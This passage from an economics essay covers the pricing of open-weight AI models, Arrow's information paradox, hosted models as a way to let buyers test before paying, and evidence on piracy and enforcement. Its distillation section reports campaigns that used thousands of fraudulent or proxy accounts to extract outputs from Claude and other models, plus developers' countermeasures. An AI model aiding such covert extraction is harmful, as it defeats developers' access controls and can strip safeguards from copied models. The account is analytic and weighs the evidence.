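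For model weights, the first seller's head start can be very short. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $128,000 a minute. A model that earned as much as all of Anthropic's products together would bring in only $2.7 million in the 21 minutes it takes to copy Kimi K3, while a leading training run costs hundreds of millions. But a competitor also has to find processors and get the model working on them. If that took a week, the first seller would take in about $1.3 billion, before the cost of running the model. Boldrin and Levine's argument is therefore much stronger for a model that is hard to set up than for a song, though the scarce good that week is mostly working servers rather than copies.

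Moonshot had such a period after it released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow. It could not take full advantage of it, because demand exceeded its capacity within days and it had to stop accepting new subscribers.

Boldrin and Levine's wider attack on patents has some support even from economists who build the kind of models the two criticise. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Competition, Patenting, and Innovation*, Aghion, Howitt and Prantl (2013) call it "a sound idea" that weaker competition can harm innovation, and acknowledge that Romer's model and an earlier one by Aghion and Howitt leave this out.

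### What it costs to run a published model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the price of the file is zero, but the price of using it is not. A host that rents its servers can estimate its running cost as:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

One user ran Kimi K3 on two machines with sixteen H200 processors in total. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each processor, the machines would cost $48 an hour. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives Kimi K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens a second for one user. If every user got that speed, the cost per token would depend on how many users the machines served at once.

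| Users served at once | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118,000 | $405 |
| 10 | 1.2 million | $41 |
| 27 | 3.2 million | $15 |
| 100 | 11.8 million | $4 |
| 200 | 23.7 million | $2 |

Each user's answers slow down as more people share a machine, so the last rows may be optimistic. The pattern doesn't depend on the exact rent. If the host serves 100 users for a month, copying the weights for $156 adds less than two cents per million tokens, so the marginal cost is effectively the cost of processor time.

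Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. With these assumptions, a host that matched its price would break even with 27 users at a time, not counting what it earns from input text. With 100 users at a time, it could charge $5 and still cover its rent. A host with few customers would lose money at that price, so price competition favours the hosts that keep their machines busiest, but it will not bring the price near zero.

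Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If they have to pay for that agreement, the fee sets a floor under their prices. DeepSeek's R1 had a permissive licence, and Taboga notes that this tied the price of running it to the cost of renting processors instead of letting a single seller set it.

### What users pay for open and closed models

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek set that price itself at launch, so undercutting by other hosts cannot explain R1's low price.

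Kimi K3 was not cheap in the same way. Taboga compares its prices with those of other leading models around the time of its release, and also gives the cost of running each one through the same tests. The test cost is the better comparison, because some models need far more tokens than others to finish a task. Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median.

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
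|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

The cheapest model to test was closed, and Kimi K3 cost more than three times as much as GLM-5.2, although both have open weights. According to *Anthropic*, by the investor-research site Sacra, the company has since priced its closed Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, which is below Kimi K3's launch price. Prices in this table seem to follow model quality more closely than whether the weights are public.

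A broader comparison from the previous year found a much larger price gap. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology followed daily use of the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, about one-eighth as much. Closed models still had nearly 80 percent of the use and about 96 percent of the revenue, although open models scored about 90 percent as well on average.

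Nagle and Yue calculated that customers who moved to a better and cheaper open model wherever one existed would cut their costs by more than 70 percent. The same reduction across the whole market would save about $25 billion a year. The figure leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle says can be considerable because companies build so much around the model they already use. OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of spending on running models, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try an open one. If even they mostly paid eight times as much, Bertrand's assumption that everyone buys from the cheapest seller describes this market poorly.

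The ratio does not measure how far closed models are priced above their running costs, because part of the difference may come from larger models needing more processor time per token. Separating markup from cost would require the closed developers' accounts.

Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors thought were most exposed. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, fell by 35 percent, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell by 17 percent. Futures contracts linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8 and 5 percent respectively. This pattern is consistent with competition being fiercest between the closest substitutes. Taboga warns against attributing the falls to the release, because other news was moving markets on the same days and the futures were thinly traded. He expects open-weight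 models to shift profits towards companies with distribution, loyal customers and their own servers, rather than to eliminate profits.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic published its accounts in late 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If competition had pushed its prices down to the cost of running models for customers, its revenue would roughly equal that cost. Sacra gives the computing figures from the amended filing, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the adjusted margins.

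| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue divided by computing and infrastructure costs | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, which left about 42 percent of its revenue for everything else. Its margin on running models could be higher, because the $9.9 billion includes computing for purposes other than serving customers. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, point out that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, which inflates the percentage if the marketplaces keep a share. Before the filing became public, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated a gross margin of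 about 44 percent for the second quarter. The most plausible reading of these figures is that prices are well above running costs, but not many times higher.

Anthropic still made an operating loss. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic looks rather like the firms in Romer's growth model, since it charges well above marginal cost but has little profit left after paying to develop its next models. But one quarter is thin evidence, especially for a company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year.

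Prices also appear to be under pressure. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, about 5 percent of the second quarter's total. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason, but lower running costs could have had the same effect.

Stratechery argues instead that prices are still high because there are too few processors to meet demand for the leading models, which lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge much more than they could if processors were plentiful. It also questions whether Chinese models cost less to run, and suggests they look cheap only next to prices that the shortage has inflated. If so, today's margins are weak evidence of whether switching costs and better models could keep prices high without the shortage.

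The end of the shortage might lower prices more than the three-supplier example implies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed computing and infrastructure commitments of about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year, while its customers can leave at any time. A company that has to pay for processors whether or not it uses them saves very little by leaving them idle. Suppose processor time costs $4 per million tokens, and $3 of this is already committed. In a slump, the company would do better to sell at $2 than not to sell, and a competitor in the same position would do better to sell at $1.90. The price could then fall below the full cost of running the model, let alone the cost of training it.

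## Can information be shown or sold without giving it away?

A shopper comparing two telephone directories on CD already knows what a directory is good for, but a company offered a new manufacturing process cannot judge it without hearing what it is. Arrow described this difficulty in the same 1962 paper in which he explained how one buyer can become a rival supplier. A buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

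Arrow called this a fundamental paradox, but said it doesn't arise if the seller keeps property rights over the use of the information, because the buyer can then look at it first and still has to pay before using it. The paradox therefore matters only where those rights are incomplete, and Arrow thought no amount of legal protection could make them complete.

### What a buyer will pay for an idea unseen

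Suppose a chemist offers a glassworks a way to save fuel. Half of all such ideas are worth $100 to the glassworks and half are worth nothing, and only the chemist knows which kind this one is. If the glassworks has to decide without hearing the idea, it will offer at most ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50. If the chemist explains the idea first, the glassworks will know what the idea is worth, but it will pay nothing if no law stops it from using the idea anyway.

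A chemist with a good idea may then prefer to keep it. If she could earn $60 by using it in her own small workshop, she will turn down $50. Chemists with worthless ideas will gladly accept. The glassworks can work this out, so it will expect every idea for sale at that price to be worthless and will stop offering $50. The good idea then earns $60 in the workshop instead of $100 in the glassworks, and $40 of value is lost. In 1970, George Akerlof described the same kind of collapse in the market for used cars, whose sellers also know more than their buyers.

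If the chemist could earn only $30 in her workshop, she would accept $50 and the market would survive. But good and bad ideas would sell for the same price, so she would have little reason to make hers better. Suppose she could guarantee a good idea by spending $20 on extra testing, which would add $50 to the idea's expected value. The glassworks could not see whether she had done the testing and would offer $50 either way, so she would skip it.

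Arrow expected buyers who can't inspect information before paying to rely on the average value of similar information in the past. That works badly when the same information is worth different amounts to different people. Suppose geological surveys are worth $50 to mining companies on average, and a new one costs $60. No company relying on that average will buy it, even though it would be worth $200 to the company that owns the land next to the surveyed site.

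### Ways to let the buyer look first

A patent gives the seller the kind of right Arrow had in mind. The glassworks can read the patent, see that the idea is worth $100, and negotiate a licence. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both sides better off than if the chemist had kept the idea.

In a 2008 paper, Joshua Gans, David Hsu and Scott Stern tested the effect of patents by studying when technology start-ups licensed their inventions. A patent application can take years, and for most of that time nobody knows which claims the patent office will allow. Start-ups became significantly more likely to sign a licence after the office had allowed their patents, whereas the date of its decision would have made no difference if people could trade ideas without difficulty. Some start-ups had signed earlier, so a patent was not essential. It mattered most where sellers lacked alternatives such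 as copyright, a reputation or a broker. Both sides also learn from the decision how broad the patent will be, so some buyers may have been waiting for that information, and the sellers may not have feared theft.

An inventor without a patent may still be able to get paid for an idea after revealing it, by threatening to take it to a competitor. In 1994, James Anton and Dennis Yao published a model of this for an inventor with no property rights and little money. Suppose the idea is worth $100 to a company that has it alone, but only $30 each to two companies that both have it. Once the first company has seen the idea, it would lose $70 if the inventor told a competitor, so it has a reason to pay for silence. An inventor with a worthless idea can't make this threat, so the company doesn't need to worry about paying for a bad idea.

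The inventor still has the idea after being paid and could sell it again. The company can prevent this by paying a share of its profits instead of a fixed sum. If the competitor would pay the full $30, the inventor does better by not selling again as long as the share is at least 43 percent, because a second sale would reduce the company's profits by $70, and 43 percent of that is about $30. This fits Anton and Yao's conclusion that such an inventor can get a sizable part of the idea's value. But the method depends on few people having the idea, and it doesn't help a seller who wants to keep it that way, because carrying out the threat would give the idea to someone else.

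Reputation can also replace legal rights, though it does little for newcomers. In a 2014 study of the market for film ideas, Hong Luo compared screenwriters who describe an idea to a studio in a meeting with those who write the whole script first. Copyright protects a finished script much better than a bare idea. Luo found that buyers were reluctant to meet unproven writers who had only an idea, so these writers had to finish the script or give up. Experienced writers could get meetings at any stage, and tended to sell their weaker ideas early and their better ones later.

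Sellers can also reveal only part of the information. Someone selling 1,000 sales leads can let the buyer pick 50 at random and check them, which gives away 5 percent of the list and shows fairly well what the rest is worth. The chemist cannot do this if the whole idea is to use a different fuel.

The remaining remedy is a confidentiality agreement, in which the buyer promises not to use or repeat what the seller reveals. This gives the seller something like Arrow's property right, but only against that buyer. The buyer also has to sign before hearing the idea, and so accepts restrictions without knowing what they cover. Many investors and film studios refuse to sign because they hear so many similar ideas. A studio that is already developing a film about a bank robbery does not want to be sued by the next writer who proposes one.

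Courts sometimes infer a promise to pay even when nobody signed a contract. In 1949 Victor Desny telephoned the office of the director Billy Wilder with a story about a man trapped in a cave, dictated a summary to Wilder's secretary, and said that he expected payment if Wilder used it. Wilder later made *Ace in the Hole*, a film on the same subject. The story was based on real events that anyone could have found in newspapers from 1925, but in 1956 the California Supreme Court allowed Desny to argue at trial that Wilder had implicitly agreed to pay. Such a claim helps a seller who can identify the buyer and afford a lawsuit, as ProCD could in its case against Zeidenberg.

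### How a hosted model lets customers test before they buy

Model weights would be very hard to sell by letting buyers inspect them, because nobody can tell how good a model is by looking at a trillion numbers. A buyer has to run the model. If the developer hands over the file for a trial, the buyer has the whole product before deciding whether to pay.

Hosting avoids this by letting a buyer test a model without receiving its file. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can spot errors in prescriptions. It can send the model 500 old cases whose right answers it already knows. At 2,000 output tokens a case, the test uses a million tokens, which would cost $15 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, plus a little for the input. If the model gets 440 of the 500 right, the hospital can expect it to get about 88 percent of similar cases right, give or take three points. The hospital has then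 learned most of what it needs to know without receiving the model's weights.

The hospital still pays for each later answer before seeing it. But it buys thousands of them and has a good record of past answers, so their average value, which Arrow considered a poor guide, works well here. If the answers get worse, the hospital can stop paying. Hosting largely solves the paradox for the weights, but the answers can still help a competitor.

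### How answers can train another model

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can transfer abilities from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The student learns to give similar answers without receiving the teacher's weights, and it may be built quite differently.

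Much distillation is legitimate. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for making their own distilled models. The dispute is about companies that distill another developer's model without permission.

A competitor that asks an AI model to fix some code pays the same price as a programmer who only wants the fixed code, but it also gets a training example. The publishers that Liebowitz studied could charge libraries extra for journals because they knew which customers were libraries. An AI developer can't charge competitors extra in the same way, because it cannot tell from a single question what the customer will do with the answer. It can forbid customers to train competing models, but then it has to find out who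 is breaking the rule.

Buying a model's output costs little compared with building a leading model. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that three Chinese companies obtained between 150 and 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At $25 per million, the price Anthropic later charged for the output of Claude Opus 4.8, those tokens would cost between $3.75 million and $10 million. A leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The difference is not the companies' total saving, because they still had to pay for their own training. But it shows why a developer would lose out even if every customer paid the full price.

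Measures against distillation can restore some of the uncertainty that hosting removed. Many American developers hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which makes the answer less useful for training but also harder for an honest customer to check. US agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If a developer wrongly suspects the hospital, the hospital will get worse answers without knowing why, and its test of 500 cases may no longer predict the quality of the answers it receives.

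Customers also have secrets, which limits how closely a developer can watch them. Many businesses use models through cloud companies, and CNAS quotes a promise by Amazon's cloud division that it does not share customers' questions or the answers with the developers. This protects a hospital's records, for example, but it may also prevent a developer from noticing that a customer is copying its model through distillation.

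### What the companies and agencies allege

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had fraudulently opened over 24,000 accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs for distillation. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name the company behind it.

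The US government then made broader accusations. A White House memo in April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation that named the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

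The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If the allegation is right, some of the abilities Anthropic kept on its own servers have reached the public in Kimi K3's downloadable file, without any leak of Anthropic's weights. Just Security adds that the original developer's safeguards do not necessarily carry over to a distilled model.

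Parts of the advisory are hard to follow. It states that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may mean later versions, but those two models could not have contributed to R1's original success. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes openly. These oddities do not refute the main accusation, which several American companies have made separately, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

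The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In 2025, in material published with its *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek had denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This does not address the later allegations about Claude, but it points to a leak that developers can hardly prevent, because customers publish answers all over the internet and any later model may learn from them.

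Just Security also raises what it calls the hypocrisy question, since American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. The people who published that material faced a version of Arrow's problem too, because they could show their work to readers only by putting it where a developer could copy it.

### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. That evidence shows that the companies thought the answers were worth a lot of effort, but not how much the answers improved their models.

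The amounts look large or small depending on the comparison.

| Data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Google's reported campaign, by Lambert's method | 1 to 2.5 billion |
| Examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1, estimated by Epoch AI | 6.4 billion |
| Claude exchanges by the three companies, estimated by Lambert | 150 to 400 billion |
| Text used in the first stage of training DeepSeek's V3 | 14.8 trillion |

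A third of the Claude tokens would be 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, so CNAS exaggerates when it argues that even a third would exceed that data "by orders of magnitude". The companies also did not take equal shares. If exchanges were of similar length and DeepSeek and Moonshot split the roughly three million that were not MiniMax's, each had two to six times R1's fine-tuning data. That could still matter a lot, because fine-tuning uses few, carefully chosen examples, and a company can aim its questions at the skills its model lacks. But all the Claude tokens together equal only 1 to 3 percent of the text that DeepSeek used in V3's first stage of training.

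CNAS has other evidence. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved some publicly available models' scores on particular tests. A researcher at Fudan University wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has a less developed industry for supplying expert training data, so its AI companies may have a greater need for answers from American models. And firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for distillation if it didn't work.

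This evidence makes it likely that distillation helped, but does not show how much. CNAS explains that measuring the effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the two runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but this might be because science and coding are easier to distil or because Chinese developers work hardest on the skills that customers pay for.

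The same progress has other possible explanations. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. The evidence supports his claim better than the agencies' stronger one. Anyone can buy answers from a leading model, yet few companies have produced anything like Kimi K3, so the answers must be much more useful to a developer that already has good engineers and many processors.

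Blocking distillation would therefore slow such developers by an unknown amount. American companies and the government are trying to stop it, but a letter quoted in Lawfare describes another distillation campaign weeks after the White House promised in April to act.

### Showing evidence to an outside evaluator

AI developers sometimes need to convince people who are not customers. A government may want to know whether AI is speeding up a company's own research, because that would leave less time to prepare for more capable models. The best evidence is in the company's internal records, which would also help its competitors. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives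 outside evaluators access, and they report their conclusions.

The chemist could do the same. If she and the glassworks both trusted an independent engineer, the engineer could examine the idea and tell the glassworks only that it was worth $100.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in this role at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's small team saw test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

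Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

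An independent engineer is most useful when any competent person would reach the same answer from the same evidence. METR, however, writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Readers who cannot see the evidence therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

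In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions. She also sees a benefit in competitors learning from the published evidence, since AI companies find it hard to share details privately and learn about each other's work mainly from what is public. Anthropic, however, redacted the report to keep some information from competitors. Companies can serve both aims by publishing how they make models safe and withholding how they make them capable. But evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is evidence about risk, and it may also show a competitor how to speed up its own research.

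The arrangement left METR free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

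## Does enforcement or convenient legal access do more against piracy?

If Newell is right that piracy is a service problem, piracy of the works a lawful shop sold should rise when the shop gets worse. If enforcement works, sales should rise when a tough law takes effect or a big piracy site closes. Economists have tested both predictions. It is hard to know what would have happened anyway, since piracy also changes with school holidays, new releases and faster connections. Most of the studies therefore compare the people, titles or countries that an event affected with similar ones it did not affect. If music sales rise by 48 percent in a country with a new law and by 25 percent in its neighbours, researchers attribute the other 23 percentage points to the law. That is right only if the country's sales would otherwise have grown at the same rate as its neighbours'.

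### What happened when NBC left iTunes

In 2007 the American television network NBC fell out with Apple, which charged the same price for nearly every episode in its iTunes shop. On 1 December Apple removed NBC's older programmes. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) tracked pirated downloads for two weeks on either side of the removal, using Mininova, then the most popular index of files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network. They compared NBC's programmes with those of ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes.

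Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4 percent more than piracy of the other networks' programmes, with an error range of 3.4 to 19.4 percent. This was about 48,000 extra downloads a day, more than twice the roughly 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. People do not seem to have switched to DVDs, since NBC's box sets sold no better on Amazon than its competitors' did.

Danaher and colleagues suggest that removing 23,000 sales could produce 48,000 pirated downloads because much of the difficulty of piracy lies in getting started. Suppose that learning to use BitTorrent and getting over any scruples is as unpleasant as losing $20, and that each download afterwards is as unpleasant as losing 10 cents. Someone who wants ten episodes will buy them on iTunes for $2 each, because pirating them would be as bad as losing $21. If iTunes stops selling them, some of these customers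 will learn to pirate. From then on they will compare 10 cents with $2 and watch many more episodes. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because the margin of error is wide enough that the extra downloads may have been fewer than the lost sales.

The same reasoning implies that lost customers are hard to win back. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7 percent relative to the other networks, but the drop was not statistically significant. The new television season began at the same time, which made the figures very noisy.

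The removal also led to new pirated copies. In the following two weeks, 147 more NBC episodes appeared on Mininova, including whole seasons of *Xena: Warrior Princess* that had been for sale on iTunes but unavailable on Mininova. No new episodes from the other networks appeared.

Improving lawful access seems to reduce piracy. MESA's *HITS Keynote STREAMING SHARING STEALING* (2016), a set of conference slides, lists an 18 percent fall in piracy after ABC's programmes went onto the streaming site Hulu in 2009, and a 6.5 percent fall for older films that a studio added to iTunes. Delay also reduced sales, by 2 to 3 percent for every ten days between a DVD's domestic and international release.

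### Free films for people who already pirate

The NBC episode concerns customers who were buying until the shop no longer offered what they wanted. Established pirates may behave differently. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) reports a randomised trial, the best way to separate an offer's effect from what would have happened anyway. A large telecommunications company randomly picked households from customers who had used BitTorrent and gave them ten film and television channels free for 45 days from December 2014. Viewers could watch anything from the past week at any time, so the package worked rather like Netflix. It normally cost $13 a month. The final sample was 10,225 households, half of which received the free channels.

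Those households watched 4.6 percent more television and downloaded 4.2 percent less data, but they were no less likely to use BitTorrent. The estimated difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

One reason is that the channels rarely showed what these people wanted to watch. Godinho de Matos and colleagues built a system that recommended films to each household based on its past downloads. On average, the channels carried only 15 of a household's top 150 recommendations. Households with a better match responded more, and the paper's estimates imply that a perfect match would have lowered the chance of using BitTorrent by about 18 percentage points. That is a long extrapolation, since the channels carried no more than 54 percent of any household's top 150.

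The trial probably understates what a good service can do. The researchers recorded only whether a household used BitTorrent at all during the 45 days, so a household that went from forty films to two would count as unchanged. The sample also leaned towards the most active pirates, because they were the easiest to spot. Some households hardly used the channels they were given, and some that received no gift bought the channels themselves.

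Still, the trial gives reason to doubt that convenient legal access alone can solve the problem. Godinho de Matos and colleagues estimate that these households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's American one, which then had 5,600 titles. Netflix's standard price at the time was $8.99, according to Quartz. Even a catalogue that size would have matched only about half of what the households wanted. (The Motion Picture Association of America funds the research centre that helped to fund the study, but had no control over the work.) Piracy habits have also changed since the trial. Quartz reports that by the time the results came out, only 15 percent of people who pirated the latest season of *Game of Thrones* downloaded it, while the rest streamed it.

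### Music by subscription and music without locks

Subscriptions have a better record in music. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) found that Spotify displaced piracy. According to Hypebot, they compared countries where Spotify grew rapidly with countries where it did not. But Spotify also displaced purchases, at a rate of one track sale for every 137 streams. The lost sale was worth $0.82, while the streams brought in about $0.96 at $0.007 each. Given the uncertainty in these figures, Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that streaming left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged.

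So a lawful service can draw people away from piracy without increasing sellers' income. The comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because Spotify may have grown fastest in countries where people were already losing interest in both buying and pirating files. Waldfogel had also been a consultant to Pandora, another streaming company. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018), uses the growth of streaming between 2013 and 2015 and measures the services' combined effect.

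The four largest record companies removed copy protection from their catalogues at different times, so Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, could compare unprotected albums with albums that were still protected. Removing the protection raised digital sales by 10 percent. The sample was 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*.

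TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?* reports that sales rose 30 percent for lower-selling albums and not at all for the best sellers. This pattern suggests that people discovered little-known albums through copies their friends gave them, which famous albums don't need. It fits less well with buyers simply disliking the locks, since hits should then have gained too. However, Zhang measured sales rather than piracy, and unprotected files also let new shops sell music for Apple's players, so part of the 10 percent gain may come from having more places to buy.

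### Laws that threaten people who download

France's 2009 anti-piracy law, known as HADOPI after the agency that runs it, introduced a system called graduated response. The agency sends two warnings to the holder of an internet account used for piracy. After a third offence within a year, it can refer the case to a court, which can suspend the account for up to a month. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared the four major record companies' iTunes sales in France with their sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. From the end of March 2009 until May 2011, French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than expected from sales in the other countries.

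The rise began in the spring of 2009, while parliament was still debating the law and French searches for "HADOPI" were peaking. The agency sent its first warnings only in September 2010, and no court had punished anyone by the end of the period the data cover, so if the law caused the rise, it did so through publicity and fear.

Rap and hip hop, which French people pirated most, gained 30 percent. Rock and pop gained 17 percent, and a group of rarely pirated genres, including classical and jazz, gained 7 percent. Differences in piracy would explain that order, whereas an Apple advertising campaign in France would probably have raised all of them by similar amounts. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the gains differed between genres.

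Only France had the new law, so anything else specific to France in those months counts as an effect of the law. TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French sales climbed more steeply before March 2009 than afterwards. This objection is weak because sales were also climbing in the other five countries, and Danaher and colleagues found no reliable difference between the French trend and theirs before the end of March.

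It is less clear whether the law was worth its cost. Danaher and colleagues estimated the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year, assuming independent labels gained as much as the majors. About 70 percent of that, or €9.7 million, would go to artists and labels, while the agency reportedly cost €12 million a year to run. The estimate leaves out films and CDs, so the full benefit could be larger. The recording industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the results and write a plain-language version. Danaher and two co-authors, Smith and Telang, later complained that others had read things into the study that they never intended.

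Sweden's law on identifying file-sharers took effect on 1 April 2009. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16 percent and increased music sales by 36 percent over the first six months. The effects then disappeared almost completely, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement.

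*Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), an earlier version of the work, shows how the fear wore off. Traffic was 22.5 percent lower in the first quarter, 14.3 percent lower in the second, and close to normal by the end of the year. Copyright holders had gone to court only a few times, and appeals had so far prevented the release of any names. Film did not benefit noticeably, either in cinemas or on DVD. Traffic is also an imperfect measure of piracy. If Swedes took up legal streaming faster than Norwegians and Finns did, total traffic could return to normal while piracy stayed somewhat lower.

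Digital music sales did not fall back with the rest, and TorrentFreak (2014) reports that the published study found the same. In a Swedish survey two months after the law took effect, 60 percent of people who shared files said they had stopped or cut down because of it. A year later, 56 percent of people who were downloading less gave Spotify as a reason, while 34 percent gave the law. Over the same year, the share of Swedes using Spotify's free version rose from 23 to 42 percent.

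*Catch me if you can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) describes the French and Swedish effects as both fading after six months. This fits Sweden, but Danaher and colleagues found no statistically reliable decline in France over two years. The French agency's waves of warnings may have kept the threat of punishment credible in a way that a few stalled Swedish lawsuits did not. However, French sales had already held up for more than a year before the first warning.

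### Closing one site or many

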